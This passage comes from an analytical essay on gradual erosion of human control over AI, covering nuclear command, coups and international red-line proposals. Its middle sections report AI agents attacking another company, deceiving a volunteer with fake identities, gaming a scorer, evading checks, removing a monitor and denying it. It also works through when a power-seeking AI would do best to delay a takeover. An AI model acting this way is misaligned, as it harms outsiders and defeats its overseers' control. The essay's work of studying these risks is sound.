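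Advice on targets raises a similar problem. Software could first rank the options, then list only three, then mark one as the best, while the president still made the final choice. Gizmodo mentions a study in which chatbots, including Claude, launched nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of war games. Losing a game has no consequences for a chatbot, so the figure is a poor guide to a real crisis, but it is a reason to examine such software's recommendations carefully.

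Time is the hardest of these to limit. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and a president may have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. If AI cut the assessment of a warning from eight minutes to one, the president would have seven more minutes to think, which would increase human control. But a military that came to rely on the one-minute assessment might dismiss the people who could do it in eight. If a rival later moved its missiles closer, the extra minutes would disappear, and nobody would be left to check the software.

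The American nuclear policy review of 2022 went further than the Lima statement. It committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. That wording would cover a job like Petrov's, but it also reintroduces a question of degree, because somebody has to decide which actions are critical.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

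Human control over force has usually depended on the people who carry out orders as well as the person who gives them. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that anyone who wants to seize power has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building for the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev, and the coup collapsed. AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle, especially if they were built to be loyal to one leader. Amodei made the narrower point that autonomous weapons cannot be relied on for the "critical judgment" that troops show every day.

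Replacing people a few at a time hides how much protection is lost. Suppose an illegal order needs ten units to carry it out, each unit has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it.

| Human units left, out of ten | Chance that at least one refuses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 89% |
| 9 | 87% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0 | 0% |

Replacing the first unit lowers the chance of a refusal by less than 3 percentage points and replacing the last lowers it by 20, although every replacement looks the same in the army's budget. These figures assume that units decide independently. In reality, one unit's refusal can spread to others, and a ruler can pick the units he trusts.

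One reply is that human refusal was never very dependable. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army court-martialled him, and other commanders carried out the order. Frightened conscripts mostly obey, and a well-designed AI system might refuse illegal orders more consistently. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves recommend building systems that will not help with a coup.

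This reply is persuasive, but the dispute over Claude shows an obstacle. The Pentagon cited Claude's refusals as evidence that relying on it was unsafe, and the appeals court agreed that the worry was reasonable. A government could accept refusals of illegal orders and still reject refusals based on limits a company had chosen, but the two may be hard to tell apart in an emergency.

Ten units that run the same model would probably all refuse or all obey. If that model has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that any unit stops the order is also 20 per cent, compared with 89 per cent if each unit decided independently. Machine refusal can replace human refusal only if it is nearly certain and no single official can remove it. One update could make every copy of a model obey, whereas a commander has to persuade or replace disobedient soldiers unit by unit.

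## AI systems that overstep their permissions

Companies and governments can widen AI's authority even when the systems do exactly what they are told. In 2026 several systems also did things nobody had told them to do. They broke into another company's computers, pressured a stranger through fake identities and removed a monitor. These incidents raise the possibility that an AI system could use salami tactics itself. Whether they are signs of that depends on what such tactics would look like when an AI system uses them.

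### Small steps or a single attempt

The usual argument that AI might seek power is that staying switched on and gathering resources would help with almost any goal. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) illustrates this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a system might resist its owners without any malice. The argument applies whether it does so in small steps over a year or in one afternoon.

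Maass's defender gives way when r > v(i + x), that is, when the harm from responding exceeds the loss the response can be expected to prevent. For the developer of an AI system, r is low at first because engineers can stop a run in minutes, and v is close to 1 because the system usually can't run anywhere else. They should stop it over even a small trespass, if they notice it. If the company later relies on the system to write its software and monitor its security, r will be much higher and v lower. A system seeking power would therefore do better to avoid causing alarm until then.

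Waiting has its own risk, though. Developers release new models every few months, and a successor may not share its predecessor's goals. A rival's system may also seize control first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 5 per cent chance of seizing lasting control today, and that growing dependence adds 5 points a month. Each month there is also some chance that the developer retrains or replaces it, which would end its chance of seizing control. Waiting another month improves its odds only if the chance of getting through the month without being retrained or replaced, multiplied by next month's 10 per cent chance of success, is higher than today's 5 per cent.

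| Monthly chance of replacement | Best time to act | Chance of success at that point | Chance of lasting that long and succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | After 8 months | 45% | 19% |
| 40% | After 1 month | 10% | 6% |
| 60% | At once | 5% | 5% |

So frequent replacement should produce earlier and weaker attempts, which would at least warn people. But if a system's successors inherit its goals, perhaps because developers train them in similar ways, waiting still serves those goals even when each version lasts only a few months.

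The system in the table takes nothing while it waits, because people are handing over authority anyway. An unauthorised step would risk discovery and would raise the developer's estimate of x, the losses still to come. A patient system would therefore do best to behave perfectly and accept each new permission. Bostrom described this in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called the moment when the good behaviour stops a "treacherous turn". Incidents are therefore hard to use as evidence, because a system that gets caught is not acting like Bostrom's patient planner, and a system with a clean record could still be one. Small unauthorised steps would suit a system that needs something people won't grant it, such as a hidden place to run, and can take it in pieces too small to attract attention.

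In a scenario some researchers expect, agents first keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company and then weaken the monitoring that might find it. The company keeps supplying computing power, trains better models and delegates more of its work to the compromised systems, until those systems control the company in practice. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar ending in *What failure looks like* (2019), in which systems that seek influence behave well as long as that benefits them, and many fail at the same time during a crisis such as a war.

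Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the *decisive* hypothesis, AI causes extinction or permanent decline through an abrupt, large-scale event. She attributes this view to Bostrom and to Toby Ord, who wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". On the *accumulative* hypothesis, which she defends, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. These disruptions include manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs.

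Part of this disagreement is about words, since Ord's definition excludes a set of events that is only "bad in sum". Even an accumulating process reaches a point after which recovery is impossible, though people might identify it only afterwards. A more substantial question is how much a society repairs between disruptions. If each disruption takes 5 points from a stock of 100 and nothing grows back, the stock runs out after twenty disruptions. If 4 points grow back each time, it lasts for about a hundred, and if all 5 do, it never runs out. The accumulative hypothesis therefore requires damage to outpace repair for a long time.

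Neither hypothesis settles whether anyone is using salami tactics. The disruptions in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis need not come from a single actor, so it is closer to the gradual drift that Kulveit and his co-authors describe. An AI system could also use salami tactics to prepare a decisive event, for example by collecting access for a year and then locking everyone out in a day. As long as developers replace models often and can stop them easily, a long campaign by a single system seems less likely than a quick attempt to take something within reach, unless goals pass from one version to the next.

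### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident of 2026 happened in July, when hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer.

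OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training in the spring. On 12 May an agent left a note asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet without OpenAI's permission. By late June agents had gained administrator rights over a shared service inside the company, and on 4 July the service crashed under their traffic. Security staff closed the holes they knew about and rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' message board. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board. Between 10 and 13 July they took over servers at Hugging Face and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then turned back to OpenAI's network, until an alarm on 19 July led staff to start shutting the tests down.

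The sequence closely resembles Schelling's child at the water's edge, because each step went a little further than the last one that nobody had stopped, but the agents' reasoning suggests something less deliberate. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, read about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning before they acted. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Within a few hours the agents had a way to cheat on every problem, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained this way. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. They tried to falsify records of their own actions, mainly to fool the scorer,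 and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

The agents gained nothing by attacking another company. They did it to get round a rule that wasn't in force, since OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer. Many were also stuck on problems that may have had no solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

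The agents tried again after OpenAI erased their board, as someone using salami tactics would, but they made no effort to keep their steps small. They crashed a service their hosts depended on, and then hundreds of them attacked a well-known company. This was opportunism, and OpenAI made it easier by running the tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. The company later found that its ordinary instructions and software for ChatGPT could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests by more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that its existing monitors, had they been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

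OpenAI reported that attempts to probe the limits of its systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them. Just as a state that gets away with a probe learns that probing is safe, a model can learn to overstep when training rewards the runs in which overstepping worked. A series of growing trespasses can then develop without any agent planning it, and a developer that overlooks the first few may be training the model to attempt the next.

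The agents also accepted permission from one another. One paused because its task did not cover attacking real outside systems. Another posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. Others called the attack unethical and refused to join. A rule that an agent must get approval before acting does not restrain it if another agent can give that approval.

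OpenAI had chances to stop this earlier. An internal team noticed the message board and the internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July crash did not know what the team had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs. Each part of the company saw only some of the steps, so nobody could connect them.

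The independent investigation can't rule out a longer plan either. Greenblatt says it covered almost only 7 to 13 July, and that the agreement with OpenAI limited it to the agents' behaviour. Its scope excluded the message boards of May and the break-in to OpenAI's network after 13 July, the periods when a plan spread over weeks would show. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should establish whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs taught them to behave this way.

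### The British tests

A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same kind of problem in its own tests. AISI is a government laboratory that examines advanced models before and after their release. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

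If each run used one model, Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. These counts can't be used as rates for the two models because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages that offered to cooperate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse accounts it had set up, and later agents found the messages.

In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who ran the project and used fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The volunteer refused. Of the year's incidents, this one comes closest to a deniable probe, because the agent adjusted to resistance and considered returning under a new name.

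However, the agent was doing this to finish an exercise, and AISI bore some of the responsibility. It had given the agents open access to the internet, switched off the developers' safety filters to measure the models' full abilities, and never told them to leave real people alone. In some runs it had set up the task wrongly, so the agent concluded that no permitted solution existed. These faulty setups explain only part of the behavior, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI also can't say when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

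The agent that targeted the volunteer planned several steps ahead, but for a limited goal. AISI published no evidence that it aimed to keep what it gained after the exercise. The incident therefore shows deliberate deception to complete a task, combined with poor configuration.

AISI's own mistake was more like the gradual change that affects defenders. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and was too slow to revisit that judgment as the models improved. The permission stayed the same, but agents could do more with it, so AISI delegated more without deciding to. After its alarm went off on 28 July, it stopped every run within an hour. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time.

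### A model that OpenAI withdrew and restored

OpenAI gave a few employees a model that could work alone for very long periods, then withdrew it and later allowed limited use again. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why. In one case, staff told the model to post the results of a programming contest only to Slack, the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's rules asked entrants to publish on a public site. The model followed the contest's rules and spent an hour finding a way past the restriction that should have kept it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at that point.

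The model seems to have faced two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. OpenAI quickly took the post down, but other contestants had already seen the idea, so even this trivial step could no longer be reversed. A series of record-breaking entries went on to cite the idea, and Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 used it in an entry and gave credit.

In another case the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and an automatic check stopped it. It then found a way to do the same thing without triggering the check, and openly told its user that it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that each step "can look acceptable on its own" while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. That is close to a definition of salami tactics, although someone using them deliberately would be unlikely to disclose the plan.

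OpenAI responded with a monitor that judges the whole sequence of a model's actions in a session, and can pause the work and ask the user to look. The company tested it by replaying a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. One of these missed cases was a failed attempt to get into other employees' machines for no good reason. If staff rate each miss separately, a series of small trespasses will look unimportant, which is the same mistake the monitor corrects within a single session.

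OpenAI published this account on 20 July and reported no serious breach since the model had returned several weeks earlier. The same day, its security staff worked out that agents running mainly on another model had attacked Hugging Face. The monitor covered the setting where the first problem had appeared, but the attack came from tests that had no such monitor.

### Pauses and a shelved release

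In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the decision on the 18th. OpenAI cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when the company published its report on the attack.

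A second pause followed on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had also failed. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, with no live internet access for the models.

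Two models interfered with oversight inside OpenAI within a week, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them*. On 3 October, staff told GPT-6.1 Sol to read a channel of messages without posting anything. It found possible misconduct by another system but did not send an alert, because it had been told not to send messages. Obeying an instruction too literally is nearly the opposite of seeking power, although the model's silence would also help systems that were secretly conspiring. On 6 October, GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring safeguard while completing a programming task, and denied it when asked. The denial is more worrying than a careless mistake would be, because it may have been an attempt to hide the removal, though it may also have been a false account of careless work. OpenAI began to examine whether its agents have a wider tendency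 to avoid oversight.

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI acted on the kind of small oversteps that make up most of the year's record, without waiting for a large one. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

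It is hard to tell whether the replacement met the standard that GPT-6.1, the shelved model, missed. OpenAI's safety document for the new model, which thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes at length, compares it with GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. The new model did about as well on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Faulty reporting was one of the two problems that had kept GPT-6.1 off the market. The new model may still be much better than GPT-6.1 on both counts. But OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 because it fell short of what the company "wanted", so the company can decide for itself when the next model is good enough.

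The agents in these incidents were trying to finish tasks, and they used whatever openings they found. None of the incidents shows an AI system carrying out a planned series of small steps to gain lasting authority. The behaviour would matter even if it never became strategic, because a system that treats every limit as an obstacle can take a lot of authority without intending to keep it.

### When an accident works like a probe

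The accidents of 2026 were probably real accidents, which may make them harder to respond to than a deliberate probe. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If a rival state says its convoy took a wrong turn, people suspect a lie and may respond anyway. But a harsh response to a real accident looks unjust, so the victim lets the matter go, which sets a precedent for the next victim.

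A developer can benefit from repeatedly accepting the risk of an accident, without planning one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving out a safeguard saves the developer 1 on each test, and that one test in twenty goes wrong, costing the developer 5 and outsiders 50. Over twenty tests, the developer saves 20 and loses 5, a gain of 15, while outsiders lose 50. None of the accidents is deliberate, but the developer would still choose to leave the safeguard out. If it also had to pay for the outsiders' loss, it would lose 35 overall and would put the safeguard back.

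So the response should depend on what happened, not on the motive. In Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, the security expert Bruce Schneier makes this point by comparison with dogs. The owner is responsible for a bite, and "the dog went rogue" is no defence. The same article reports that a dozen states are suing OpenAI. California's complaint, filed on 17 November, mentions the Hugging Face attack, seeks civil penalties and accuses the company of knowingly testing models with strong hacking abilities without proper oversight. That charge concerns the company's precautions, so it could succeed even if the attack was unintended.

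The article also describes milder cases in everyday products. Workers at Meta wrote more than two dozen internal posts about unprompted actions by its agent Muse, which had read an employee's private messages. A spokesman called both the access to private messages and the unprompted behaviour "isolated incidents". At NewCore, a firm that sells security for AI agents, two of xAI's agents made 31 unsuccessful attempts in five days to get into employees' accounts. One owner had told an agent four times not to act on its own, but the next morning it tried every application it had ever been connected to. NewCore has a commercial interest in such stories, and hallucination (the production of false statements) may explain some of the reports about Muse, as Meta suggests. But these incidents happened in ordinary use, not in difficult tests, and calling each one isolated encourages people to judge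 it separately from the others.

Investigators have one advantage over a government dealing with a foreign rival: they can often read the model's reasoning. METR and Redwood used that reasoning to establish why agents had attacked Hugging Face. This advantage may be shrinking. According to the safety document that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at escaping this kind of monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If that continues, developers will have less evidence to tell an accident from a probe, and their assurances that something was an accident will be less reliable.

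### Whether restoring access moves the threshold

After each incident OpenAI stopped something and later brought it back or replaced it.

| What OpenAI stopped | What came back | The new terms |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of the long-running model | Limited use, by early July | Tighter, with a monitor that follows whole sessions |
| Cybersecurity tests, after the crash of 4 July | The same tests, within days | Known holes closed, but no monitor on these tests |
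| Training of its most capable models, from 20 September | Training, on 1 October | Tighter, with no live internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November | Hard to compare |

The record is fairly good when judged by what the models are allowed to do. The one clear failure was the restart in July, when staff repaired the damage without finding out what had caused it, and the agents were back within days. After the attack, restrictions on training became stricter, and OpenAI wrote in November that training without live internet access was the responsible approach for now. It also stopped relying on sandboxes alone and now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools.

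As with the Critical rating, expectations matter here. By autumn, a serious incident was expected to lead to a halt of days or weeks, then repairs, then a return to work, and a company in a race can plan for that. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while the September pause lasted 11 days. Halting for good after any incident would be worse, since it would give developers a strong reason to hide what their systems do. OpenAI has disclosed a lot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

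The type of incident that leads to a halt matters as much as the length of the halt. OpenAI paused training after agents attacked another company and after a model reached the internet. When Astra removed a monitor and denied it, OpenAI rated the incident highly critical, and its reported response was to update Auto-Review, an automatic check that now blocks attempts to disable monitoring. A smaller response was reasonable because the company found no one outside it who had been affected. But if the size of the response depends on the harm to outsiders, interference with oversight will draw the mildest response, and an AI taking authority in small steps would choose that kind of violation.

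OpenAI staff must now pause any activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, whether or not people outside the company have been harmed. OpenAI is also setting clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Those people all work for OpenAI, though its internal Safety Advisory Group may review their decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Earlier in the year, outside reviewers from METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they said in October that they had not verified the fixes.

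## Proposed limits on AI, tested one by one

AI companies wrote most of the limits they now operate under, and they can rewrite those limits. Scientists, politicians and campaigners have therefore asked governments for limits that no company could change by itself. Three of these proposals have drawn especially prominent support, but none is yet binding international law.

### Three proposals

The earliest of these proposals came from a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that 24 people signed the closing statement. They included the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial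 Intelligence* (2024) set out five limits. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive their makers about whether they might do any of these things.

The scientists then presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Toby Ord, who attended, found "remarkable agreement" there, Silicon UK reported. The loose wording probably made agreement easier. Systems must not "unduly" increase their power, "substantially" help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious" losses. Two scientists could both sign that and still disagree about whether the 2026 attack on Hugging Face crossed the line, because it was plainly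 an autonomous cyberattack, but whether the losses were serious is a matter of opinion.

In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two non-profit groups, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers define a red line as a specific prohibition on a use or behaviour "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The signed text contains no specific prohibitions. The organisers list ten examples separately, including bans on social scoring and on AI systems that pass themselves off as human, but endorse none of them.

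A month later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a much more definite demand. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supported building it. One signatory said in Asia Times that this went further than the well-known open letter of 2023, which had asked only for a temporary pause. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and right. A commenter on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post about the demand, cited a poll in which 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI held back until it was proved safe and only 5 per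 cent supported fast, unregulated development.

### What came of the Global Call

The Global Call's organisers said either of two results would meet their deadline. The General Assembly could pass a resolution that welcomed the red lines and invited negotiations, or ministers from a group of willing states could announce talks on a binding treaty. By late November 2026, with about five weeks left, governments had done neither.

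The nearest thing to success came on 21 September, when the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders endorsed it at first. They asked companies for compulsory testing before release, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Such an institution could be useful. In Weingast's account, citizens fail to resist a ruler partly because they have no shared signal that he has overstepped, and a summons to an emergency meeting would give states such a signal.

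However, the leaders did not set any thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the text is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), the organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause, preferring rules and oversight that would let people keep using the technology. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' efforts but wanted "practical solutions".

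On 9 November, President Macron brought governments and seven companies together for the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

Then, on 25 November, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57 (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Russia had written it with Belarus, North Korea and others. It excludes military uses, focuses mainly on widening access to AI, and warns against monopolies. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reported that Western states objected most to the parts on sharing technology. The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft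 in December. Even if it passes, it is far from what the campaigners wanted.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, had also taken opposite positions in the Security Council in September. CNews reported that the American representative rejected global governance of AI outright, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. China is behind in AI, which makes its position easier to take.

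UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling for an international framework at a summit that the UN and Barbados held on 23 November, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). His one-year deadline, reported the next day in Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), moved the date for agreement to late 2027.

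The organisers can fairly claim that governments talk about AI limits far more than in 2025, but the Call's effect can't be separated from that of the Hugging Face attack, which the Finnish and Norwegian text mentions. By then the organisers had also narrowed their request. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they and a third group asked governments to limit "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI, until it can be done safely. They complained that "the companies set, measure, and judge their own limits".

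### Whether red lines are just regulation

Soon after the launch, a critic argued in an online exchange with the organisers that their definition of a red line describes any law about AI, since every law names something that people may not do. In the critic's view, a real red line needs a clear trigger, and drastic action when somebody reaches it. To show how little the definition ruled out, the critic made up three red lines in the same style, against AI that threatens a large share of jobs, AI that communicates inaccurate things, and AI that takes water from towns that are short of it. All three are vague and would make bad policy. The critic also suspected that signatories had agreed to very different things without realising it.

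Politicians have used the phrase just as loosely. According to AI Safety in China, Chinese premier Li Qiang said at Davos in January 2024 that human control over AI was a red line. Supporters of almost any AI policy could claim that it respects that line.

The organisers said they had deliberately left out specific lines. They were unsure of the wording, thought some versions would do harm, and expected that including one would have made the project fail. They said negotiators should settle the wording, and they had already begun working on candidates. They also denied that a limit has to fall at a natural point. The nuclear and aviation industries work with an acceptable chance of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000 a year, and they would still have a limit if that figure were ten times higher or lower.

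The critic seems right about several of the examples. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance. The organisers count this as an existing red line, but governments went on using AI for surveillance. The organisers also cite OpenAI's rule on halting development of Critical models. That rule was always a condition the company could satisfy, so it was never a prohibition in the organisers' sense.

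Whether an arbitrary number works as a limit depends on who enforces it. A speed limit of 70 is no more natural than one of 72, and it works because the police can fine drivers who never agreed to it. An aircraft maker can't sell a plane until a regulator certifies it. The rivals Schelling wrote about had no police, so they needed limits that each could recognise and expect the other to keep. Governments that want to limit one another's AI are in the same position. A national regulator could enforce an arbitrary number quite well on companies in its own territory, though it would have to keep refusing requests to raise it.

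### Eight limits and six tests

The cases from war and the laboratory suggested six tests for a limit: whether it is all-or-none, whether everyone can see a breach, whether it stood out before the dispute, whether the defenders agree on it, whether they can bear the consequences of responding, and whether they can keep it without giving up too much. The table applies these tests to eight limits, most of which appear in some form in the three proposals. The marks are judgments, and a specialist might well change several by a grade.

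| Limit | All-or-none | Visible breach | Stood out early | Defenders agree | Affordable response | Cheap to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| No machine choice of human targets | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| No unauthorised self-copying | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, if early | Yes |
| No AI building its successor without people | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
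| People can always shut a system down | Partly | Only by testing | Yes | Yes | Yes, if early | Less each year |
| Human approval of each irreversible act | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| A cap on training compute | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| No superintelligence | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Adding up the marks would be misleading, because a limit that fails only the visibility test can still be worthless if someone has a strong reason to cheat.

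### Nuclear launch and human targets

China's position on nuclear launch changed quickly. In 2024 GZERO Media reported that China had not signed an agreement reached at an international summit and, according to the White House, had refused to commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans. That November, President Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should make those decisions.

A government would probably first let software launch missiles only after an attack had destroyed the capital and killed everyone with authority. Supporters could argue that this took the decision away from nobody, which would make it easier to accept than letting software start a war. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, which by most accounts left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. Replacing those officers with software would look like a minor upgrade to a system that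 everyone hopes will never be used.

A rival nuclear power has the strongest reason to object, but it would probably never find out. If it did, it could withdraw its own promise or put its forces on higher alert, but either would make both countries less safe. The officers who operate such a system and the legislators who fund it are better placed to stop it, because they can know about it in advance.

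Critics of red lines often complain that people treat them as permission for everything short of the line, and this limit shows why. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described his country's defence perimeter in the Pacific and left South Korea outside it. North Korea invaded the South five months later. Some blamed the speech, though historians disagree about how much it mattered. A promise that AI will never decide to launch may similarly encourage governments to let it judge warnings and rank targets.

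The Global Call's version would also keep AI out of "critical command-and-control decisions". The organisers describe this as a principle the United States and China have already accepted, but the two presidents spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. If campaigners treat the narrow promise as the broad one, they give up the argument for keeping AI out of the other critical command-and-control decisions.

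The limit on machines choosing human targets is in a much weaker position. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty in November, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Activists quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armies have already used drones that can strike targets independently, though only in a few places.

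For an army that has not yet crossed the line, a plausible first slice is a gun that guards a fenced strip of land where nobody is supposed to be. Anyone who gets in has climbed a fence and ignored the signs, so the government can say that the intruder made the choice. The army could then widen the strip, or set up the same gun around a camp and later on a convoy. The states that want a treaty would have to respond, for instance by refusing to supply parts or to train with that army, but most of them have little to withhold from the countries that build these weapons.

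Some defenders of autonomous weapons argue against a ban because a machine doesn't panic or take revenge, and might recognise a civilian at night better than an exhausted conscript would. If so, more people would die under a ban. Part of the answer is that the number of wrongful attacks depends on how many strikes an army carries out, as well as on the error rate. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack civilians in 3 strikes out of 100, and machines in 1 out of 100. If machines make it so easy to attack that the army carries out 1,000 strikes instead of 100, the number of wrongful attacks rises from 3 to 10. Nobody outside an army is in a good position to check the error rate or the number of strikes.

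### Copying and successors

A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers that store what it has learned, and a copy of them either exists on another machine or does not. Banning unapproved copies would take away almost nothing useful, because hardly anyone wants them.

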